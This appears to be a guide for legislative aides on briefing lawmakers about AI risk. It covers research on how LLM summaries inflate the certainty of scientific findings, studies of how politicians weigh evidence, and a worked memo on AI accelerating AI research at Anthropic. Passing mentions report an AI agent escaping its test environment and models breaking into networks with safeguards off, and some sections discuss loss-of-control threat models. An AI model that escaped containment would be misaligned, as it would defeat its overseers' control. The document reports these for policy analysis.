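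Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process rules govern how developers work, as a requirement for nutrition labels does for food companies. They accept that scientific uncertainty can justify delaying a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. They list 15 goals, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess risks. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one.

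Their opponents reply that speculative harms can justify any rule, so the person with the most frightening scenario would win every argument. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same objection to extinction forecasts. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep their existing approach until they understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. His firm invests in AI companies, so his interests deserve the same attention as those of the five authors.

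The reply is strong against a ban or a moratorium and weaker against an incident report, whose cost is limited. But the process rules also have costs. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering models "practically negligible" without estimating it, which is the kind of confidence they criticize in others. They point out that the largest developers have already promised to assess risks, but those promises don't show what the rules would cost a small company.

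The historical examples of tobacco and fossil fuels are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the warnings in both cases turned out to be right. In the 1970s, by contrast, biologists mistakenly feared that moving genes between organisms might start new epidemics. The US government set safety rules for the experiments in 1976, no such epidemic followed, and officials easily relaxed the rules within a few years, once they had the evidence.

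The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Bommasani, the 2024 article's lead author, also wants policies that help produce evidence. They still disagree mostly about which rules commit a government too far, and an aide can help by sorting a bill's provisions by how much each one commits the government. In the Obernolte-Trahan bill, for example, requiring companies to publish safety frameworks would produce information, while overriding state laws for three years would be a much larger commitment.

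### When a chatbot writes the summary

The AI tools that aides use to condense documents can remove qualifications too. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI-written summaries with the originals. It checked for three changes that broaden a claim: dropping a quantity, so that "some patients" becomes "patients"; changing a result from the past tense to the present; and turning a finding into advice. In one case, researchers had found that two specific doses of a diabetes drug worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people. A summary by Meta's Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option."

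Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, 89 of Llama 3.3's and 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made most of them draw broad conclusions more often, and raised ChatGPT-4o's count to 80. On full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries by medical experts. Some of these changes are mild, such as "was common" becoming "is common." Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't judge whether the broader claims were true.

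Newer models have similar faults. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models reword single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. A sixth model then judged whether each new version sounded more or less certain than the original. On average, GPT-5.4 nano changed the certainty in 30% of its sentences and Llama 3.3 in 49%. When asked to rewrite a finding as newspaper copy, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Flash changed it in about 75% of theirs. Most of the models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

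The errors can also accumulate. Claude made 20% of radiology sentences more certain after rewording them once, and 40% after five rounds. Something similar could happen when an aide has a chatbot summarize a report, shorten the summary, and then turn it into talking points. Better instructions reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The figures are rough because the volunteers who checked the judging model often disagreed about which sentence was more certain, and because most of the models tested were small and cheap.

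*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries written by people with those by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models, on material that included European Union laws. Human judges preferred the human summary 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. People's summaries were more informative and more faithful to the source, while those by GPT and Claude read more smoothly. That smoothness can make an aide less likely to check a summary. Companies have since released stronger models, so an office should test the one it uses.

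Legislatures have moved from blocking AI assistants to supplying them. The US House barred staff from using Microsoft's Copilot in March 2024 because it might leak House data, then in September 2025 announced a trial of it for up to 6,000 staff. Security rules don't stop these tools from dropping the "may" from a sentence. An aide can guard against that by keeping results in the past tense and restoring the numbers by hand.

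Readers also broaden claims. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people research conclusions with and without qualifications. Compared with most scientists, laypeople thought unqualified statements such as "statins reduce the risk" applied more widely and were more credible, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still. Readers may therefore take "AI agents escape their test environments" to describe most agents, a mistake that "In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment" doesn't invite.

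### Hedging until nothing is left

An aide who has learned all this may start adding "may," "could" and "some experts believe" to every line. "AI may pose significant risks under some circumstances, although more research is needed" is true, but the same could be said of many technologies, and it doesn't help a member decide how to vote. Writers hedge like this partly because nobody can prove a vague sentence wrong.

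The Brier score, on which lower is better, penalizes false certainty. An expert who calls events certain and is wrong a quarter of the time, roughly like Tetlock's experts, averages 0.25. Someone who answers "50%" to every question gets the same score. An expert who says 75% about the same events, and is right 75% of the time, gets about 0.19. On this measure, claiming certainty and refusing to commit are equally bad, and the remedy for both is to state the level of confidence the evidence supports.

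The next table shows both faults in claims about AI.

| Too firm | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| AI can hack any company. | AI has implications for cybersecurity. | The best models can break into a simulated company network that nobody is defending. Evidence about defended networks is limited. |
| Even the lowest estimate of extinction is 10%. | Experts disagree about extinction. | In a 2023 study, the median skeptic put existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1% and the median worried expert at 25%. |
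| There is no evidence that the model is dangerous. | The model's risks remain uncertain. | Testers looked for this ability and didn't find it, but their test could have missed it. |

Before a memo goes out, the aide can compare each important sentence with the sentence it came from. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) lists four things to compare: whether one thing causes another, how certain the claim is, how widely it applies, and how sensational the language is. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions that cover certainty in more detail, such as whether a summary presents a preliminary finding as established fact, or one study's claim as a general consensus. An aide can use these questions to check drafts written by colleagues or chatbots.

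Those comparisons catch only changes from the source, so the aide also has to check that the source has data behind it and that no one has left out the lowest or highest estimate. It also helps to ask what would make a vague sentence false. If nothing would, the sentence needs a number, a date or a named source.

A colleague who hasn't seen the evidence can test for both faults in a few minutes by reading the memo and estimating how likely the harm is. If the estimate is 60% and the source's figure was 20%, the wording is too strong. If the colleague can't give an estimate, the memo contains too little information.

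## How lawmakers and their staff take in disputed evidence

A member can misunderstand a memo that states every claim at the right strength, because people interpret evidence in light of what they already think. Most experiments on this tested students or online volunteers. A smaller number tested politicians and officials, who sometimes react differently from the public.

### Politicians and unwelcome numbers

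In November 2014, researchers invited all 2,445 city councilors in Denmark to take an online survey, and 954 did. Danish parties have long argued over whether public or private providers should run public services. The councilors gave their views on this, then saw invented satisfaction figures for two schools or two road-maintenance suppliers. In these figures, 84% of parents or residents were satisfied with one provider and 75% with the other, but the table showed only raw counts, so the councilors had to work out the rates.

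When the suppliers were called A and B, 73% to 77% of councilors picked the better one, whatever their politics. When the suppliers were labeled "public" and "private," councilors' answers depended on their politics. Between 84% and 98% of those whose views best fitted the data were right, compared with 38% to 61% of those whose views clashed with it most.

More evidence did not reduce this bias among the councilors, though the researchers had expected it to. In a third experiment they compared public and private rehabilitation centers and gave each councilor one, three or five sets of figures, all favoring the same type of center. When the private centers did better, the gap in accuracy between the two camps grew from 28 points with one set to 50 with five. The councilors who liked the result became more accurate (77% to 92%), while the others barely changed. The gap grew about as much when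 the public centers did better, though that increase wasn't statistically significant. Among 1,006 Danish citizens who took the same test, extra evidence made no clear difference.

An aide who adds four more studies to win over a doubtful member may therefore mostly help the members who already agree. But the figures were fictitious, and few of the councilors were full-time politicians.

A related experiment with 889 of the councilors added the need to defend one's answer, which is common in politics. Some were told in advance that they would have to write an argument suitable for someone who disagreed. The table shows the estimated share of councilors at each extreme of opinion who identified the better supplier of elder care.

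| | Data fitted their views | Data clashed with their views |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 92% | 57% |
| Politicians who had to justify their answer | 98% | 44% |
| Public | 83% | 32% |
| Public who had to justify their answer | 81% | 47% |

Having to justify an answer seemed to make the public less biased, though that result was only marginally significant. It made politicians more biased, even though a separate test found that it made them spend longer on the information. The effect came from councilors with at least five years in office, who tended to argue from local conditions when the data went against them. The comparison by time in office was unplanned, so it is only suggestive, but it fits with the fact that voters punish politicians who change their minds, since experienced politicians have had more practice at holding their positions.

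### When officials do change their minds

American results are more encouraging. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, surveyed 690 local and state policymakers about needle exchanges, genetically modified food and rent control. Some read one extra sentence saying that experts at several universities had studied the question and concluded, for example, that rent control doesn't increase the overall supply of affordable housing.

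That sentence moved opinions on genetically modified food and rent control toward the experts by about half a step on a seven-point scale. The shift on needle exchanges was about half as large and could have been due to chance. Lee concludes that officials moved toward the evidence whether or not it suited their party. But in one of the checks in Lee's appendix, the sentence on rent control raised the share of Republicans who shared the experts' position by about 21 points and the share of Democrats by only about 5. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran Lee's analysis and found it almost perfectly replicable.

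The Danish councilors had to interpret a table, whereas Lee's officials received a conclusion and the names of the professions behind it. That may explain much of the difference. Lee's result also applies only partly to AI because, as Gaines points out in *Does expert opinion matter to politicians?*, experts largely agreed on all three topics. An aide can report that kind of agreement about AI's hacking ability but not about the risk of extinction.

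An experiment by Bergan and colleagues, described in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, found that the quality of the evidence also mattered to 232 elected local officials. Some read strong evidence from several large studies, and others read weak evidence, such as a local news story about one small program. Strong evidence raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, and weak evidence barely changed it. The texts came from real sources, so they may have differed in ways other than the strength of the evidence.

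### What officials notice in a study

Officials seem to pay much less attention to the quality of evidence when it is one of many details in front of them. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed pairs of invented programs to 1,713 American local government employees, 2.5% of them elected, and asked which program, if either, they would recommend. Each program was described by up to 15 details, such as cost, sample size and political support.

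Employees were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a program with a large effect than one with no effect. Favorable rather than unfavorable politics added 8.9 points. Using a randomized experiment instead of a focus group added only 2.2 points, a difference that could be chance, and raising the sample from 20 people to 5,000 added 3.2 points. Employees also rated programs with large effects as better studied (by 0.33 standard deviations), although the researchers had assigned effects and methods at random. Only 0.7% of the people invited took part, and most participants were Democrats, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

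If members read risk estimates in the same way, a startling probability will seem better researched than a dull one, but nobody has tested whether they do. Large effects were also more than 10 percentage points more likely to receive a recommendation when stated as percentage changes than as percentage-point changes. An estimate that moves from 0.1% to 1% has risen by 900%, or by 0.9 percentage points. Giving both the old and new estimates avoids having to choose between these descriptions.

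Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, measured how far people move when they see a new result. They found their 400 participants through workshops and headquarters of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. The group included researchers and aid staff, and about a fifth were policymakers. In theory, a person should move by this rule:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (result − old estimate)

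k = variance of old estimate / (variance of old estimate + variance of result)

Suppose an official expects a program to raise school enrollment by 2 points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a study finds 5 points. If the study's standard error is also 1, the official's estimate should move halfway toward the study's finding, to 3.5 points. If the standard error is 3, the estimate should move only a tenth of the way, to 2.3 points.

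Participants tended to make too little distinction between precise and imprecise results, though the evidence for this was weak in some tests. They also changed their beliefs more in response to good news than bad. Vivalt and Coville calculate that, after six studies, a typical participant would expect an effect about 9% too large, with a range around that estimate 31% too narrow. Policymakers started with higher expectations than researchers and were more confident in them, despite knowing less about the programs. All three groups updated in similar ways, so a doctorate may not protect an aide from these biases.

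Two of their results are useful for briefings. People took better account of precision when they saw a sample size instead of a confidence interval. And when participants divided real money between two programs and further research, wide intervals did lead them to give 5.7 points more to research.

### Stories, colleagues and constituents

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed US state legislators about AI and tracked who clicked on a fact sheet or story, or signed up for a webinar. Some legislators received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, others received expert information, and a comparison group received only basic facts about the organization. Stories raised engagement by 30%, and expert information did about as well, according to an excerpt from their article on The Living Library. The increase is relative, so it would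 mean, for example, 13 in 100 legislators engaging instead of 10. Clicks and sign-ups don't show whether legislators believed what they read.

To test briefings, the political scientist Adam Zelizer worked for a caucus in a Southern state legislature, where he met about 75 legislators and briefed each on four bills chosen at random from 16, as he explains in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. According to the Niskanen Center, lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues and follow them when they change position. An office with time for one careful conversation about AI may get the most from it by choosing the member whom others ask for advice.

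Congressional aides can misjudge what their constituents want. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018), chiefs of staff and legislative directors from 91 congressional offices estimated how much their constituents supported five policy proposals. Their guesses were wildly inaccurate, according to Columbia Magazine's *How Congress Misreads Public Opinion*. Staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for information had more distorted views. An aide who leaves out a risk because "nobody back home cares" should check a poll first.

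### Ranges, gaps and quarrels

Researchers who study how readers react to scientific uncertainty often distinguish between numerical ranges, admitted gaps in knowledge, and reports that experts disagree. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 48 experiments. In those experiments, most of the harm, such as lower credibility, came from reports of disagreement, which never had a positive effect. Ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none.

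The results of a newer analysis of 43 articles partly match those of the earlier review. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, found that admitting a gap made a message slightly more credible (0.09 standard deviations), while reporting disagreement had a negative effect (0.12). They also contrast numerical ranges with the gain from admitting a gap, so ranges may not be as harmless as the earlier review suggests.

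These effects are small. With a difference of 0.12, a randomly chosen reader who had seen the disagreement would respond less favorably than one who hadn't about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In an earlier experiment with 2,247 American adults, *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, Gustafson and Rice (2019) found that expressing uncertainty usually made little difference. Tone may matter as well. Sedona Chinn and Sol Hart found that both disagreement and incivility reduced people's attention to research and their acceptance of it, according to The Badger Herald.

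All of these readers were members of the public. *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* (Lee, Nyhan and colleagues, 2021) compared American officials with the public and found the officials better informed but just as divided by party over facts. Officials may therefore cope better with an unfamiliar range, but there is little reason to expect them to be calmer once a dispute becomes partisan, as the one over AI began to in September 2026.

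An honest briefing on AI catastrophe has to include the experts' disagreement, even though this can reduce a member's trust. Some loss of trust is justified, because a member who learns that experts are split should rely less on any one forecast. But the member may also start to distrust claims that nobody seriously disputes. An aide can limit this by putting the settled claims in their own paragraph and explaining what causes each dispute, such as different views on how fast AI will gain new abilities. Quoting one side's insults distracts members without informing them about the evidence.

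### What a campaign heard in Parliament

Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, Leticia García Martínez of the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 70 British lawmakers, usually with a colleague. About a third were from the House of Commons, a third from the House of Lords, and the rest from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. García Martínez estimates in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 80% to 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of tools like ChatGPT. Though one aide thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", staff knew slightly more than the lawmakers.

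Some lawmakers were surprised to learn that the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lawmakers sometimes suspected the companies of exaggerating to attract investors. One assumed that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. Others asked how governments could manage AI when they couldn't keep videos of suicides off the internet.

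The most basic gap in lawmakers' knowledge was how AI is made. García Martínez told a reader that some lawmakers thought that if an AI system misbehaves, an engineer must have programmed it to. Developers instead train these systems on huge amounts of data and can't fully explain the resulting behavior. A member who doesn't know this will find loss of control either absurd or easy to fix. Some also thought a system must be conscious or evil to deceive people. Party mattered less than personal background, such as experience with regulation or a technical education.

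This is a campaigner's account of her own work. Lawmakers who agree to a 45-minute meeting are probably more curious than the rest, and no comparison group heard a different pitch. García Martínez reports that one in three agreed to support the campaign publicly. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* lists 125 supporters by May 2026, 93 of them in Westminster. Those figures measure persuasion, and a lawmaker can sign without understanding where experts disagree. The reports of confusion are more credible, partly because they don't flatter the people whose support the campaign wants.

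ControlAI has mainly published totals for the United States. It had briefed more than 90 congressional offices by March 2026, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), and it now counts over 100 briefings for members of Congress and staff.

News reports give a better idea of what American lawmakers ask. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* describes a House gathering where Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, and William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked about AI-generated pornography that uses a real person's likeness. Others raised energy use and the refusal of AI systems to carry out lethal military orders. Catastrophe came up more at a hearing on artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most tasks. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to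 AGI* reported that Representative Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many colleagues.

An aide can introduce AI risk through members' own questions. A member who worries about an AI refusing a military order, for example, is already asking who controls the system.

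### Choosing the form of a briefing

Officials notice the size of a result and overlook how researchers obtained it, so a briefing should state the main limit in the same sentence as the finding. "With safeguards off and no one defending the network, two AI models broke in every time" is less likely to be repeated without its conditions than a finding with a methods note below it. Where most experts agree, the majority view should come first, because readers in Koehler's study were less willing to act on expert opinion when the dissenting view came first. When experts are evenly split, nobody has found a neutral order, so an office could alternate which side goes first.

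The main text should be short because congressional offices already have a lot to read. Noveck (2025) told a House subcommittee that Americans send Congress more than 81 million messages a year, which is about 150,000 for each voting member. The Danish results also suggest that many similar studies won't persuade a reluctant reader. They don't show that a single study would, but they are a reason to put the best evidence on each side in the main text and the rest in an annex.

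An aide should put numbers beside terms like "very likely," which readers of climate reports misjudged even with a table of definitions. The aide should also calculate any rates, because the Danish councilors had to work them out from counts, and their politics could influence that step. Sample sizes, such as "11 skeptics and 11 worried participants," are easier to grasp than intervals. If the evidence is thin, the list of options should include paying for more of it.

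Each view should have a named source, with a few words on what that person knows and stands to gain. García Martínez found that the claim "AI poses an extinction risk" raised doubts about the speaker, while the list of people who had signed the 2023 statement made lawmakers want to hear more. The officials in Lee's study also responded to a conclusion that was attributed to a profession. But names persuade whether or not the people named are right, so a page that names Nobel laureates on one side and only "skeptics" on the other favors the laureates.

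None of these experiments compared a spoken briefing with a written one. Officials changed their views after reading short texts, so a meeting isn't essential, but in a meeting the aide can hear a mistaken assumption, such as the one about the engineer, and correct it. Lawmakers can keep a written page, and they often asked to keep the news articles García Martínez brought to meetings. Doing both takes little time, since the aide can talk with the member for ten minutes and then leave a page to reread before a hearing.

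The conversation should come before the member takes a public position. The experiment on justification suggests that an experienced politician who expects to defend a view will interpret the next table of data in light of that view. Having voted probably makes this bias worse, though nobody has tested that.

An update after a vote therefore shouldn't read as a verdict on how the member voted. It is easier to accept if the original page named the result that would matter, because the update then only reports whether that result occurred. Each update needs a date, the old finding, the new one and what the change affects. An update might read: "In April, the best AI model finished a small, weakly defended test network in 3 of 10 attempts. In December, two newer models broke into a harder network every time, though nobody was defending it. This strengthens the case for testing models before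 release, but it doesn't show whether AI will escape human control."

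## A worked memo: is AI speeding up its own development?

AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones. If that makes the models improve faster, and better models then help more, Congress may have less time to act than past progress suggests. The memo in this section is for an imaginary committee member who will vote in January 2027 on an imaginary bill. The bill would require the leading developers to show Congress, in confidence, their evidence on how much AI speeds up their research.

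### What METR measured

The main source is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks (those with a clear goal) about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

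The estimate uses an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of the index, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

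METR also guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of 2 times. METR calls this guess substantially uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Even the people who saw it could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

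METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies later if it criticizes redactions. These conflicts are modest, and METR disclosed them all. The larger problem for a lawmaker is that outsiders can't check most of the reasoning.

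### Anthropic's numbers and its stake

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that the company's models led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's models also did the rating, and people supervised the work. The figure measures who leads the work, so it can't show how much faster the work goes.

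Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. By Cotra's account, Anthropic told securities regulators in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing later that month, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the observed progress already meets the threshold.

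Anthropic was more reassuring in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Both versions could be accurate, but only readers of the private one knew how close the company was to its own threshold.

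Anthropic has reasons both to publicize a speed-up and to play it down. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads its filing as making AI that improves itself the core of the business plan. Investors may therefore welcome news of a speed-up, while regulators may respond to it with new rules.

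Staff impressions are weak evidence. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May 2026, it found that a staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and such answers are hard to calibrate. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no." In METR's own 2026 survey, AI users thought AI had made their work about three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR doubted even those figures.

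Outside the AI companies, faster coding has led to much smaller gains in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Coding activity rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, by 140% with interactive agents and by 180% with agents that work alone. The 180% increase led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no rise in total use.

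This result is consistent with METR's. Demirer and colleagues studied ordinary software, while METR measured how good Anthropic's finished models are, so the twofold figure already includes the effect of any delays between writing code and training a better model. But the Demirer study is a good reason to keep Anthropic's coding statistics out of the memo, because a member could easily mistake a large rise in code for an equal rise in progress.

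### The best skeptical reading

The most persuasive skeptics accept that Anthropic sped up but question why. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), points out that the rate of improvement of OpenAI's models roughly doubled in 2024, when the company began training models to reason through problems, and then stayed about constant. AI agents weren't yet good enough to have caused that. The rate for Anthropic's models didn't jump in 2024 but had a jump of about the same size in late 2025. Perhaps the benefit of the same training method reached Anthropic later.

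The public record supports part of this. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures and that reasoning models seemed to be the cause. METR itself thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the change in late 2025. It claims that AI accounts for most of the speed-up now, but its reasons are redacted, so nostalgebraist could not have answered them.

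A second doubt is about the shape of the curve. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the points also fit a one-time jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, which is still a speed-up but a smaller one.

The economics of research suggest another explanation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress depends on both labor and the computing power that researchers use to test ideas:

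progress = labor^0.55 × computing^0.45

If AI doubles the useful labor, progress rises by about 46%, because 2^0.55 is 1.46. If the company also doubles its computing power, progress doubles, and the labor alone supplies a little less than half of that gain. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to add computing power as AI made its researchers more productive, and that AI's share of the speed-up then falls below 50%. METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute didn't cause the speed-up, but that doesn't rule out a contribution from more computing power for experiments.

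Tadepalli infers the extra computing partly from what a sensible company would do, which is weaker evidence than the company's accounts would be. The dispute is also partly about how to count that computing, since in this account the company buys more of it because AI has made it more useful. For the memo, nostalgebraist's objection is the stronger dissent because it relies on public data that anyone can check, so the author's anonymity matters less, and because it suggests what Anthropic's progress should look like next year.

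### The step from faster research to catastrophe

Cotra argues that a twofold speed-up is more alarming than it sounds. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing in training. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate. To double the total, algorithms must improve three times as fast, since 3 + 1 is twice 1 + 1. If researchers' labor and computing for experiments matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labor, so tripling that progress takes nine times the labor.

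Cotra's range is four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times, though METR's surveys are a reason not to rely on the match between the two figures. If each gain speeds up the next, the simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The calculation depends on how easily labor can make up for scarce computing. Cotra's formula makes it fairly easy. Demirer and colleagues estimated a much lower "elasticity of substitution" between AI and human effort, 0.25 where Cotra's formula assumes 1. If labor and computing were equally important and replaced each other that poorly, even unlimited labor would raise progress by only 26%:

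(½ × labor⁻³ + ½ × computing⁻³)^(−1/3) approaches 2^(1/3) = 1.26

That number comes from ordinary software development, so it may not apply to AI research. But it shows why two people can accept METR's result and still make very different predictions.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagree about the chance of a feedback loop in which better AI makes research so much more efficient that years of progress happen in months, even with a fixed supply of computing. Erdil gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years and thinks it is too early to pause. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%, thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and expects people to lose control unless AI companies slow down substantially.

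Even a runaway loop of AI speeding up its own development inside the companies would not settle how likely AI is to cause mass deaths. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Cotra argues that much of the policy dispute is about how quickly advanced AI would change the physical world. Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity in *AI as Normal Technology*, could accept a doubling of research speed and still expect slow effects outside the laboratory. METR, which measured the speed-up, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

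### Two ways to get the paragraph wrong

In the most important paragraph, the member learns whether AI is speeding up its own development. The bold words in each version convey most of the meaning.

The falsely balanced version:

> Experts are **divided over whether** AI is speeding up its own development. **Some**, such as the evaluation group METR, say one company's progress has doubled. **Others** attribute its progress to ordinary improvements in training, and economists have found that AI tools raise software releases by **only 30%**. **Both sides make reasonable points**, and more research is needed.

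Every sentence here is close to something a source wrote, but the first misstates what the sources disagree about. Nostalgebraist, dprkay and Tadepalli all accept that Anthropic sped up, and they dispute the cause or size of the speedup. The words "some" and "others" also give eleven weeks inside the company the same weight as comments on a forum. The 30% figure looks like a rebuttal to METR, but it measures something else.

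The overconfident version:

> AI is **now building itself**. An independent investigation **proved** that AI **has doubled** the speed of AI development, and Anthropic **admits** that it has crossed its own danger line. **At this rate, superintelligence will arrive within a year**, and **humanity is unlikely to survive it**.

"Proved" overstates a likely estimate, "AI has doubled" gives AI all the credit, and "AI development" applies one company's benchmark scores to a whole industry. "Admits" hides the fact that Anthropic was describing progress it expects. The last sentence is a chain of forecasts that METR didn't make.

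Published accounts have moved in the same direction. AP (2026) summarized METR's finding as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago," which drops both "likely" and the limit to well-specified tasks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement, moves from METR's estimate to an outcome "likely to cause everyone to die" within a few paragraphs. Mowshowitz adds that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck, but a hurried aide might copy only the frightening part.

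A reassuring paragraph can be just as overconfident. "Anthropic is merely catching up with OpenAI" turns nostalgebraist's question into a finding.

### The finished memo

Before writing the sound version, the aide has to rate likelihood and confidence. METR's interval and all its alternative estimates are above 1, and the leading skeptics agree that progress sped up, so "very likely" is fair for the speed-up itself. But the measure is one company's benchmark index, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence, so confidence is only moderate. The climate panel's rules don't allow a likelihood term at that level of confidence, so the memo follows the intelligence agencies and states likelihood and confidence in separate sentences. The evidence on the cause is too thin and disputed to assign any likelihood.

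The sound version of the key paragraph is the first one after the decision. The member's copy would leave out the bold.

> Memo, December 5, 2026: Is AI speeding up its own development?
>
> Congress must decide whether to require leading AI developers to show it, in confidence, how much AI speeds up their research.
>
> Anthropic's models are **likely** improving about twice as fast **on well-specified tasks** as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The outside evaluator **METR estimated this** from internal data and thinks the true figure could be **as low as 1.3 or as high as 3**. METR **guesses** that AI caused most of the speed-up. The measurement **doesn't show whether this leads to catastrophe**.
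>
> METR took no payment but needs the companies' permission to do such work. Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares, withheld most of the key evidence and says publishing it could help rivals. Anthropic also reports that its models led 26% of its research in August, but those models did the rating.
>
> Anthropic's progress has very likely (over 90%) sped up. We have moderate confidence in that, because outsiders can't check most of the evidence. There is limited evidence and little agreement on how much of the speed-up AI caused.
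>
> The strongest dissent comes from a pseudonymous AI writer, nostalgebraist. OpenAI's progress sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when a new training method arrived and AI could do little research. Anthropic may be getting the same one-time gain later.
>
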